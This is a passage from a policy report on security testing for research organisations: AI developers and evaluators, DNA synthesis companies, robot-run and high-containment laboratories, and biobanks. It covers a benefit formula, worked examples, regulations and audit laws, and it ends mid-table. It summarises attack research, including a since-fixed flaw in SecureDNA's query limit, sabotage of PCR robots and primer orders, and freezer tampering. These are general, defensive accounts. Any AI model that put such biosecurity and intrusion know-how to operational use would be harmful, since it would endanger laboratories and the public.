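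One of the few measured results comes from a 90-day trial at the HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology, a working genomics laboratory. Charles Frick of Johns Hopkins, whose laboratory ran the trial with CISA and others, described it at the IEEE workshop. The team installed software in the institute's security operations centre that raised an alert only when it detected a whole chain of suspicious behaviour. They tried two attacks, one to steal data and one to corrupt genomic data. The software detected both within minutes and raised no false alarms.

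That is a promising way to avoid the excess of alerts that hid the activity of CISA's testers at Organisation A, but 90 days is a short trial. Software that averaged one false alarm a month would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 90 days. The trial also used attacks chosen by its organisers. Software that waits for a complete chain of attack steps might miss an intruder who skips one, and only testers working independently of the designers could show how often that happens.

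### DNA synthesis companies

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. Their customer records can reveal what a drug company is developing or which laboratories work with dangerous organisms. The companies make DNA from a customer's file, so an intruder who changes the file changes the DNA. Many COVID-19 tests use PCR, a method that needs short pieces of DNA called primers. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University told the IEEE workshop that tampering with primer orders might cause false positives.

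Many companies also run screening software, which compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined one such system, SecureDNA, in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. SecureDNA, launched in late 2022, disguises pieces of each order, has a group of key servers scramble them, and compares the results with a database of hazards scrambled in the same way. This lets a company check an order without revealing it to SecureDNA or seeing the list of hazards.

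Cryptographers had already proved that the mathematics behind SecureDNA's software was sound. Sherman and colleagues examined how the software used it and found that the database and key servers did not reliably identify the company contacting them. An attacker who lured a company into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that company and get round the limit on queries, which is there to stop people working out what is in the database. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own copy of the software and reported it to SecureDNA, which included their fix in version 1.1.0.

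SecureDNA's team replied that most known hazards are already public and that it also monitors for unusual behaviour. Both reduce the danger, but the outsiders had not seen the monitoring code, and the list includes some newly discovered hazards that few people know about.

Sherman and colleagues knew of no earlier analysis of the design and implementation of any DNA screening system. Their own analysis was not a penetration test. They attacked no working DNA company, and they left out the biological side of the screening and low-level software faults. A company could test the whole process by adding a harmless, made-up sequence to its list of hazards and asking testers to get it manufactured. The sequence would serve the same purpose as the marker file at an AI developer. If it arrives in the post, the screening has failed, whether the testers fooled the software, switched it off or changed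 the order after approval.

Biologists also test whether screening software recognises dangerous sequences at all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which Wittmann and colleagues found that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing software did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the problem privately, and revised methods then caught many more of the variants. At the IEEE workshop, members of a biosecurity consortium said that such weaknesses tend to affect several screening tools at once. Buying a second tool may therefore add less protection than a company expects.

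Better screening software helps only with the orders that companies run through it. Sherman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no law or standard required companies to screen.

### Laboratories that robots run

A biofoundry is a central laboratory where robots carry out large numbers of biological experiments. Scientists write the instructions in software, robots move the liquids and run the instruments, and the results come back over the network. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) notes that much of this work happens remotely while the scientist is doing something else, so there may be nobody watching when a machine behaves unexpectedly.

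UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a hypothetical intruder who alters compounds on an automated production line to make the product useless or harmful. Dalal, Oren and colleagues have now demonstrated part of such an attack. They told the IEEE workshop how they exploited flaws in an open-source laboratory robot platform to make PCR tests produce more false positives. They also found a weakness in the standard PCR procedure, whose designers had prepared for accidents but not sabotage.

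When a disease is rare, a small drop in a test's accuracy can make most of its positive results wrong. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are infected, and the test finds all 100. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of healthy people, there are about 50 false positives, and a third of the positive results are wrong. If an attacker raised that rate to 5 percent, the machine would still appear to be working normally, but there would be 495 false positives, and five in six positive results would be wrong.

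Laboratories can catch some of this with negative controls, which are samples known to contain none of the target. They work best if the robot's software can't tell which samples they are, because an attacker could otherwise avoid tampering with them. A laboratory can also have a separate computer compare each set of instructions with the version the scientist approved. Testers can then try to make a harmless change to the instructions, such as swapping two samples of coloured water, and see whether anyone notices before the run starts.

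### Biobanks and groups that build biological AI models

Biobanks store some samples that nobody could collect again, such as those from old outbreaks. An attacker could destroy them by raising the temperature of the freezers. A deep freezer usually takes hours to warm up, so a separate thermometer and alarm may give staff enough time to move the samples. Keeping part of a collection at another site gives stronger protection, unless both sites use the same company for remote maintenance and the attacker gets in through that company's account.

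Biobanks and genomics companies also hold data about the people who gave the samples. These people can't change their genomes the way they can replace a stolen card number, and a genome also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to take part. A biobank's plans for recovering from an attack can't undo this loss, so it makes little sense to rely on them.

Some university groups train AI models on biological data, for example to predict how a protein will behave. If a group publishes its model's weights, theft of the weights is no longer a concern, but tampering still is. At the IEEE workshop, Dumitraș and Pop warned that someone could plant false entries in the public databases that these models depend on. Ordinary mistakes already spread from one database to another without anyone noticing. A group can keep a dated copy of its training data and investigate unexpected changes,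 though this won't reveal entries that were false from the start.

An unpublished biological model may be much smaller than a leading language model, which makes it harder to guard. At ten kilobytes a second, a thief could copy a ten-gigabyte model in less than 12 days, while a large language model's weights would take years. At one megabyte a second, the ten-gigabyte model would take under three hours. Few academic groups could build an isolated network for such a model, so it is more realistic for the university to keep these models on one well-defended system and let researchers send requests to them.

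### What the rules require

In 2023, Crawford and colleagues wrote that the main American and World Health Organization (WHO) manuals on laboratory safety did not explicitly cover risks from cyberattacks. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) has since added a section on information security and cybersecurity. Stuart Blacksell, one of Crawford's co-authors, sat on its editorial committee. The guidance's risk assessment template also covers cybersecurity, alongside alarms, staff clearance and inventory audits. The guidance binds a laboratory only if a government, funder or employer adopts it.

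The United States has binding rules for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that it controls most strictly. They appear in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A registered laboratory must have a written security plan, and the plan must cover computers as well as doors:

- Outside connections to security systems must be isolated or open only to authorised users.
- Users may see only the information they need for their work.
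- Systems that control access or hold required records need protection against malware.
- The laboratory must install software updates regularly.
- It must have a backup in case its access controls, cameras or record systems stop working.

The eCFR lists the same duties for laboratories that hold dangerous plant pathogens. Laboratories must also plan how to respond to a breach of their information systems.

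The physical rules are much more specific. For Tier 1 agents, which face the strictest general controls, a laboratory needs at least three barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must arrive within 15 minutes of the alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. These rules work well against a burglar, but someone who had broken into the laboratory's computers could get round some of them. If they stopped the alarm from sounding, the 15-minute response would not be triggered. The backup requirement applies when a badge system stops working, so it would not cover a working system that had been made to open the door for a thief.

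Maintenance rules are also stricter for visits than for remote access. A technician without government approval needs a constant escort if a visit could give them access to select agents, but a technician who connects to a security system from outside only has to log in as an authorised user. Laboratories could close this gap by having an employee watch each remote session and disconnect the line afterwards.

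The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) explains how to comply with the regulation, but its standards are low. It says that Microsoft's firewall is typically enough. Its checklist includes a question about whether a laboratory encrypts its data, but the guidance doesn't require laboratories that answer "no" to start. It tells laboratories to assess the risks to ventilation and power systems, which the regulation's clauses on information security don't mention. However, it recommends keeping the controls for these systems inside the organisation's network, behind the same firewall and antivirus software as the office computers. CISA's testers repeatedly got past such defences by phishing an employee or finding a password, and an intruder who did the same might reach the ventilation and power controls.

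The guidance also lists the minimum security information to protect, including inventory logs, passwords and emergency plans. It does not name research data, such as unpublished sequences, even though no lock or filter protects that data once an intruder is in.

The American rules on security, training and incident response require a laboratory to test its security plan with a drill or exercise at least once a year, and to record the problems found and how it corrected them. The rules do not require a penetration test. A red-team exercise would probably count as the annual drill, but a laboratory could also comply by rehearsing its response to a missing vial every year, without anyone ever trying to break into its computers.

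## Which organisations would gain most from an independent test

Skilled testers and money are limited, so funders have to choose which organisations to test. Even the organisation with the most dangerous holdings may gain little from an independent test if it already knows about most of its faults or has nobody to repair them.

A simple rule can help with the choice:

gain = A × S × R × H − C

- A is the chance of a serious attack before the next test would take place.
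- S is the chance that such an attack would succeed today.
- R is the share of that risk which the test would find and the organisation would then repair.
- H is the harm a successful attack would do to everyone, including outsiders.
- C is the cost of the test and the repairs.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a similar approach to protect infrastructure, treating risk as a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond to A, S and H. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that this was a suitable way to break risk into parts. Without R, testers would go to the organisations with the largest risks, even where a test would change nothing.

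### Estimating each factor

For A, an attack is serious if the attacker wants the dangerous holdings and has some skill. Routine phishing doesn't count, since almost everyone receives it. The estimate can draw on attempts on similar organisations, warnings from intelligence agencies and the value of the holdings to a thief.

It is best to consider one grade of attacker at a time, because S is higher and R is lower for a state than for a criminal gang. Combining the state's S with the gang's R will overstate the gain.

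Earlier tests are the best evidence for S. An organisation without them can at least check whether staff must use a second login step and how quickly it installs updates. Managers' confidence is a poor guide. Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* describes a survey in which 81 percent of security leaders were confident in their firm's security, although 31 percent of the serious faults testers had found were still unrepaired.

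R combines what the testers find with what the organisation repairs. Cobalt (2025), a company that sells penetration tests, reported that small companies repaired 81 percent of serious findings and took 27 days, while large ones repaired 60 percent and took 61 days. Cobalt's customers have chosen to pay for a test, so they probably repair more than a university laboratory without security staff would. Technicians are also worth asking about repairs, because their answers can differ from those of executives. In the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which uses Cobalt's data, 57 percent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of the people doing the work agreed.

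Repairing a third of the faults may remove much less than a third of the risk. If an attacker tries three ways in, each with an independent 50 percent chance of working, the attack succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. Closing one way in lowers that to 75 percent, which removes a seventh of the risk. Closing the second lowers it to 50 percent, and closing the third lowers it to zero. An organisation that stops after the first repair therefore gets the smallest of the three reductions in risk.

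H is the hardest factor to estimate. It should be an average over all successful attacks, including the many in which the thief never manages to use what he stole.

The cost of a test, C, varies widely. *VulnBot* (2025), a paper about an AI system for penetration testing, gives an average of about ten days for an ordinary test, and typical prices from $349 for a basic website scan to $5,999 for a more thorough scan of a web application. A red-team exercise under the EU's financial rules takes months and costs far more. C should also include staff time and the risk that the testers break something.

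### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. Harm, gain and cost are in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | A | S | R | H | Gain before cost | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with its own red team | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Small evaluator or supplier with privileged access | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 18 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| University laboratory with no staff to repair faults | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
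| The same laboratory with money for repairs | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The developer has the largest expected loss, at $120 million compared with $36 million for the evaluator. But the developer's own red team has already found most of what outsiders would find, so an independent test removes only a tenth of its risk. Nobody has looked for weaknesses at the evaluator before. If testers find about 70 percent of the risk there and staff fix about 70 percent of what the testers find, the test removes roughly half of the evaluator's risk.

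The laboratory is the easiest to break into, but a test alone achieves almost nothing there because most of the faults will not be fixed. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, Schneier argues that there is no point in uncovering faults that nobody will fix. He adds that the report could be used in a lawsuit, where the other side's lawyer would ask why the organisation paid to document its weaknesses and then did not fix them.

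Schneier accepts that a frightening report can persuade a boss to spend more. If there were a one in four chance that the report would persuade the university to pay for repairs, the laboratory's average gain before cost would double from 0.7 to 1.4. That is still far below the 3.5 it would gain if a funder promised the repair money from the start.

### What would reverse the order

Before costs, the developer would gain more than the evaluator if a successful theft would do more than $1.5 billion of harm, rather than the assumed $1 billion, or if the independent test would remove more than 15 percent of the risk, rather than 10. The second is quite possible, as SILENTSHIELD showed at an agency with its own red teams. If the test removed 30 percent of the developer's risk, the developer's gain would be 36, twice the evaluator's.

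The evaluator ranks lower if the chance of an attack on it is below about 13 percent or the harm from one is below $200 million. It could reduce the harm by working on the developer's machines and storing less on its own.

The laboratory's position depends almost entirely on H. The invented $100 million might suit a laboratory whose samples can't spread easily between people. If one successful attack in 1,000 led to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, that possibility alone would make the average harm $1 billion. The gain before cost would then be 7 without repair money and 35 with it, and the laboratory with repair money would rank first. Nobody has good evidence on whether the right figure is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

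Even moderate errors in the estimates can change which organisation ranks higher. Suppose each of the eight estimates for the developer and the evaluator has a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that the evaluator really has the larger gain before cost is then only about two in three. The difference between 12 and 18 is therefore a weak reason to choose one organisation over the other, while the difference between 0.7 and 18 is a stronger one.

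Raising R from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the laboratory's gain before cost by five, whatever the chance of an attack or the harm it would cause. A funder can therefore know that money for repairs makes a test much more useful without knowing how likely a pandemic is.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) raised the deeper objection that formulas of this kind ignore links between the factors. Suppose a laboratory holds a dangerous virus for half the year, when a theft would do $200 million of harm, and nothing dangerous for the other half. The average harm is $100 million. But if thieves know when the virus is there and attack only then, the true risk is twice what the formula gives.

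Attackers also adapt, so if the developer improves its defences, a thief may turn to the evaluator instead. If that raised A from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain from testing the evaluator would double. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis. For a funder, this means recalculating the figures after each round of tests, since the first round will have changed where an attack is most likely.

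### Choosing the kind of test

Financial regulators already select which organisations must be tested. The European Commission restricts compulsory red-team exercises to firms where the complexity and risk of the exercise are justified. Authorities consider a firm's size, its connections to other firms, whether anyone could replace its services, the threats it faces, and how well it can detect and respond to an attack. They can excuse even a large bank if this assessment doesn't justify a test. According to CREST's *iCAST*, Hong Kong's banking regulator requires banks that aim for an intermediate or advanced level of security to undergo simulated attacks.

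The same approach suits research organisations. A red-team exercise is worth its price if the organisation has basic protections in place and a security operations centre (SOC) to test. A narrower penetration test is better if most of the danger lies in one or two systems. An organisation that hasn't installed its updates should do that first, because it can know it is vulnerable without a test.

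The table lists organisations in rough order, starting with those likely to gain most. This order is a judgement based on the rule and the evidence about each sector, and the exceptions in the last column can move an organisation several places.

| Organisation | What it should do first | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators of unreleased AI models | Penetration test of logins, stored results and test networks | Lower if all the work stays on developers' machines |
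| AI suppliers with access to developers | Penetration test of software updates and remote access; a red-team exercise for the largest | Lower if their access can't lead to weights or training data |
| Large AI developers | Independent red-team exercise, partly starting inside the network | Higher if outsiders find much that the internal team missed |
| DNA synthesis companies | Penetration test of the whole path from order to delivery | Higher if a company makes long or unusual sequences that few others sell |
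| High-containment laboratories | Penetration test if staff can repair the faults; otherwise basic protections and repair money | First if a stolen sample could start a pandemic |
| Remotely operated laboratories | Penetration test of how instructions reach the robots | Higher if patients depend on the results |
| Smaller AI companies | Basic protections, then a penetration test | Higher if they hold an advanced unreleased model |
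| Holders of biological data | Basic protections, then a penetration test of unpublished data | Higher if the data would help someone make a pathogen |
| Funders | Basic protections, then a short penetration test of email and grant files | Higher if they store grantees' sensitive research plans |
| Policy groups | Basic protections | Higher if governments or developers give them secrets |

Suppliers come near the top partly because one test can protect many customers. H for a supplier should therefore include the harm to all the customers an intruder could reach through it. Suppliers that give an intruder no such route, such as a company that sells office chairs to a developer, don't belong on the list. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites Cobalt's latest report, in which three-quarters of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk,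 but 86 percent used suppliers' tools without proof that anyone had tested the tools' security.

Smaller AI companies vary more than the table suggests. A company that builds a product on another developer's model has no weights to steal, though its customers' data may still be valuable. If it trains its own advanced model, it may face the same attackers as a large developer while having far fewer staff. Small companies have a good record of repairs in Cobalt's data. But in the Cyentia Institute report, organisations repaired only 38 percent of the high-risk faults found in tests of AI systems, the lowest rate for any type of test, though up from 21 percent a year earlier. A company whose main risk lies in an AI system should therefore use a lower R.

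For DNA synthesis companies, security testing overlaps with testing for misuse. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, by a staff member at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, says that almost nobody works full-time on testing the safeguards at these companies and at AI developers. It proposes a permanent red-team unit by mid-2027, which would also cover pathogen repositories and contract research laboratories. The unit would mainly test whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous material or information despite the safeguards, which doesn't require breaking in. But it could also test security, for example by trying to change an order after screening. The proposal rightly asks for a reliable way to fix the problems the unit finds.

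High-containment laboratories should usually begin with a penetration test of data, door controls and the route to the ventilation system, using a copy of any fragile equipment. A national laboratory with its own security operations centre (SOC) could benefit from a red-team exercise, but a university laboratory without one would learn little from testers going unnoticed, because nobody was watching for them. Remotely operated laboratories need a narrower test, because most of their extra risk comes from the connection between the scientist's software and the robots.

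Funders and policy groups come last because stealing their files would usually do less harm, and because cheap measures can remove much of the risk. Ladish and Heim recommend up-to-date devices, encryption and strong login protection as a first step with a high return. A reader of their post suggested that small companies use Google's office and cloud services, its stricter account protection, and Chromebooks, which are simple laptops with little software to attack. The reader guessed, without measurements, that this would provide 80 to 90 percent of the practical protection that Google's own staff have. The advice is sensible for an institute of 15 people with no security staff.

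Basic protections offer limited defence against a state. Ladish and Heim warn that governments could target people who work on AI policy with Pegasus, commercial spyware that has taken over iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. A penetration test of a policy group's website wouldn't detect this danger. The group would do better to keep secrets off its phones, or to avoid collecting any it doesn't need.

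### Rethink Priorities' list

*Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, 2023) lists 20 promising projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Better security at leading AI developers was among the five that seemed especially promising. The team was "somewhat excited" about similar work at other organisations, such as DNA synthesis companies, major funders and advocacy groups.

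Three researchers drew up the list from about 300 ideas in roughly 100 hours of work. They spent about two minutes on each idea at first, then half an hour on each of the top 30, and consulted a few specialists. No idea got more than about an hour. They estimated a 40 percent chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research. They also warned that the list was heavily skewed towards AI because they believed that AI accounted for most existential risk.

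This modestly supports working on security at AI developers, and gives even less support for testing them. The team thought the best approach was to steer top security professionals into jobs at those developers. Hiring complements testing, because a new security engineer can fix what testers find, but the list doesn't compare the two. The list also dates from 2023. Large developers have since expanded their security teams, so one more test or recruit probably adds less now.

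On a later page, *Existential Security Incubation*, Rethink Priorities says it judges projects by their potential impact, cost, possible harm, ease of small-scale trial, and neglectedness (how little other people are already doing). In the rule, neglectedness appears mainly in R, because a test adds least where other people are already finding and repairing the faults.

### Should all the effort go to the largest AI developers?

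The case for testing only the largest developers is that they hold the most dangerous models and attract the most capable attackers. If the harm from a stolen model were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the hypothetical developer's gain before cost would be 120, and no plausible change to the policy group's figures would bring its gain close to that. The most experienced testers are also scarce, and working at a small institute leaves them less time to test developers.

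A large developer can also make its evaluators and suppliers safer by limiting their access. Suppose five evaluators can all reach the same unreleased model, each has a 60 percent chance of being breached if attacked, and a thief attacks all five. The chance that at least one is breached is about 99 percent. Tests and repairs that halve the risk at one evaluator reduce this to 98 percent, and halving the risk at all five reduces it only to 83 percent. If the developer instead gives access to a single evaluator and pays for that one to be tested and repaired, the thief has a 30 percent chance of success. The developer would lose four independent opinions of its model, unless the other four evaluators could work on the developer's own machines.

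This seriously weakens the view that neglected small organisations gain more, because a funder can spend a lot on testing evaluators one by one without protecting the model much. The view is stronger when each small organisation holds something different, such as its own unpublished virus research, because testing one of them then protects something that no other organisation would have exposed.

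The better argument for funding tests at small organisations is that they have less money. A leading developer can easily pay for a $3 million exercise, so a grant may only replace money it would have spent anyway. A small evaluator might not be tested at all without a grant. This argument fails if the developer refuses to pay for a test by outsiders, which is possible because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A large budget also doesn't guarantee that an organisation will fix the weaknesses a test finds. A follow-up audit reported by MeriTalk found that the US Defense Department had not consistently fixed weaknesses identified by its own red teams, partly because it had not assessed how they affected its missions.

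Large developers should pay for their own independent red-team exercises, and outside funders should concentrate on small organisations that hold something dangerous or have access to it. Before paying for a test, a funder should ask whether the organisation could give up the access, who will repair any faults the test finds, and whether a thief could get the same thing elsewhere. If the organisation can do its work without the access, giving it up costs less than a test and doesn't depend on the testers finding every fault.

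## Who orders a test, who sees the findings and what gets faults repaired

Whoever pays for a security test usually decides what the testers may attack and who reads their report, but may be unable to get the faults repaired. A university laboratory can buy an excellent test, send the report to its head of IT and leave every fault unrepaired, because nobody outside knows what the testers found.

### Six ways to arrange a test

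The rows for grants, insurers and charities show terms that these parties could set, and a contract can change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the testers | Who reads the report | Who can compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | The organisation | The organisation | Its managers | Nobody outside, unless a customer insists |
| Free government service | Taxpayers | The agency sends its own team | The organisation and the agency | Usually nobody, if the organisation volunteered |
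| Regulator's order | The organisation | The organisation, while the regulator checks qualifications | The organisation and the regulator | The regulator |
| Condition of a grant | The funder | The funder, or the grantee with its approval | Both | The funder, by holding back money |
| Insurer's requirement | The organisation | The organisation or the insurer | The organisation, and the insurer at least in summary | The insurer, by raising its price or refusing cover |
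| Charity | Donors | The charity | The organisation and the charity | Nobody, but the charity can pay for repairs |

A commercial contract is the easiest arrangement to set up, but the testers often report to the manager whose decisions they criticise. The board can address this by having the testers send it a copy of the report directly. Financial regulators have the most oversight, because under CBEST and the EU's rules they see the findings and track the repairs.

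A funder can pay for repairs that a grantee can't afford. It might set aside $200,000, pay $150,000 at once and release the rest after testers have repeated the attack and failed. If it held back the whole sum until then, the grantee still couldn't afford the repairs.

An insurer has a reason to demand a test, but only up to the loss it has agreed to cover. Suppose the invented laboratory from the section on underspending buys $10 million of cover, and a repair lowers its yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. The repair saves the insurer an average of $200,000 a year, so the insurer has no reason to offer a discount larger than that. If a breach would do $1 billion of harm in total, the same repair prevents an average of $20 million of harm a year.

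### What CISA can still offer

CISA's red team is still working. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) covered its latest advisory in August. After earlier reports that the agency had laid off the team, CISA said it had ended contracts, no employee had lost a job and the work continued without interruption. But contractors may have done some of the team's work, so it may not be able to run as many exercises as before. One employee told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that cuts to programmes and contracts had "significantly reduced" the agency's capacity for technical services.

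CISA as a whole shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The shortfall was still put at nearly 1,000 at a hearing in November 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House said that month that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more.

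The president's proposed budget for 2027, however, would cut $19.3 million, or about 60 percent, from the CISA team that assesses critical infrastructure, with "potentially 240 fewer" penetration tests, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These figures imply that CISA runs about 400 such tests a year at roughly $80,000 each, and would run about 160 after the cut. They don't show how many red-team exercises it could run.

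Congress may not agree to the cut. A year earlier, the White House wanted to cut $490 million from CISA, and lawmakers reduced the cut to between $130 million and $300 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Testing also depends on Congress passing budgets on time. In testimony for CISA, Gottumukkala (2026) warned that a shutdown of CISA's parent department would delay security assessments.

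In September 2026 CISA's regional staff stopped offering six free assessments because of their workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The assessments reviewed matters such as readiness for ransomware, so ending them doesn't directly reduce the number of simulated attacks. In Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs regretted the loss but pointed out that no public data showed how many organisations had used the assessments or whether they had helped.

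Officials in several American states said they couldn't get penetration tests from CISA before the November 2026 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes* (2026). In its election plan, CISA claimed that its parent department had supported these services consistently. West Virginia's secretary of state said some help had continued, including free reviews of public websites. Minnesota's secretary of state expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers instead.

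CISA's October 2026 strategy concentrates its resources on systems whose failure would do the most damage to the country. The agency will start reviewing its core services within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a yearlong schedule for the review and progress reports. A university's virus laboratory may rank below a power grid under this strategy, even if a theft from the laboratory could do more harm. Until the review is over, a research organisation would be unwise to count on a free red-team exercise from CISA.

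### Free help from volunteers and companies

DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of a hacker conference, has tried the charitable model with American water utilities. It recruited nearly 450 volunteers and spent two years pairing many of them with utilities in seven states. Its organisers say this strengthened individual utilities but could not reach all 150,000 of them, according to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026). The project has now brought in five security companies to monitor small utilities and respond to attacks, with volunteers helping to keep the cost down.

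Finding enough testers would be less of a problem for research organisations with dangerous holdings, because there are far fewer such organisations, but trust would be a bigger problem. A laboratory can't give someone met at a conference access to its door controls without vetting them, and a charity that vets its testers properly will have fewer testers.

In August 2026 the White House and the governor of Texas announced Project Watershed 250, in which government and companies together help water utilities without charge for six months. *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists red-teaming among the free services. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business are among the companies helping, according to *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). An AI developer would find such help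 harder to accept than a water utility does, because it would be letting a competitor look for ways to reach its model weights.

### What the AI rules ask auditors to check

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. It covers companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

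Law firms differ on what the auditor must examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe a narrower audit of compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks.

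On either reading, the audit checks compliance and doesn't require anyone to attempt a break-in. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the question as whether the developer has "substantially complied". If the developer's framework includes a promise of a yearly red-team exercise by outsiders, the auditor can ask to see the report. If the developer promises only "appropriate" protection for model weights, the auditor may find no fault even if no tester has ever tried to copy a marker file. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague.

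A determined auditor could still learn a lot. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Earlier penetration test reports might well qualify. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models, but someone with that expertise may know little about breaking into a network, so the audit team may need both kinds of specialist.

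Under the law, the auditor's report covers whether the developer complied and includes recommendations. A summary and a redacted version go to the public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The agency and the attorney general enforce the law, but they may have little to enforce if a fault doesn't break a promise in the framework.

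According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must let staff report concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to those who do, and give directors a summary every quarter. An engineer who knows that managers have ignored a serious fault might be able to bring it to the board's attention this way.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's law on advanced AI requires independent audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provided for a public registry of AI auditors, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, provided for state-approved private bodies that would certify developers' models, giving the developers some protection from lawsuits. A registry would help buyers check an auditor's record, but neither bill would require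 security testing.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must state which attackers their protections should stop. The chapter lists outside security reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check those protections. But signing is voluntary, and signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims, so a signature doesn't prove that outside testers have attacked the company's systems. In August 2026 the European Commission asked developers about their security practices. Their answers could reveal more if they include testers' reports as well as written policies.

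Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could fit that description by commissioning a red-team exercise or by just reading the company's policies.

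Anthropic also committed that month to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026). Embedded evaluators could see from week to week whether staff repair faults, which an annual auditor can't. They will do this only if their terms cover the company's security as well as its models.

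### When the audited company pays

Auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient with their clients. Illinois bars auditors with financial conflicts of interest, but developers still choose and hire their own auditors. A regulator or funder could weaken this incentive by collecting the fees and assigning the testers itself.

The funder could also have a second team repeat some of the tests. Suppose a testing company can keep $500,000 in future fees by leaving a serious fault out of its report. If the funder repeats one test in ten, and the second team would find the fault 70 percent of the time, the company has a 7 percent chance of being caught. Hiding the fault pays unless being caught would cost the company more than about $7 million. If the funder repeats one test in three, that threshold falls to just over $2 million, and losing a few large clients could cost that much.

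Assigned testers may know less about the organisation than testers it has worked with for years. An assumed-breach test and a good briefing could make up for this.

### When compliance takes the place of security

Critics of mandatory testing argue that organisations will do only what the rule requires. The worry is reasonable, because a security team with 20 spare days a month may spend 15 of them collecting evidence for an auditor, which leaves five for repairs.

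Much of the problem comes from rules that organisations can satisfy by writing documents. A rule could instead require testers to start with a researcher's account and try to copy a marker file. The organisation could still protect that file better than everything else, so the testers should choose where to put it, within limits that keep the real data safe.

A mandatory test does little harm to an organisation that did no testing before, but it may waste time at one that already runs a good testing programme. Regulators can accept that programme as a substitute if outsiders carried out the tests and the organisation shares the unedited findings.

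### Publishing results without publishing the faults

A full report is too sensitive to publish while the faults remain unrepaired. CISA avoids this problem by describing attacks in detail without naming the organisation. That works in a country with thousands of utilities, but only a handful of companies would fit an anonymous report on "a leading AI developer", and the technical details might reveal which one it was.

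An organisation can publish a partial account under its own name:

| What it publishes | What readers learn | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
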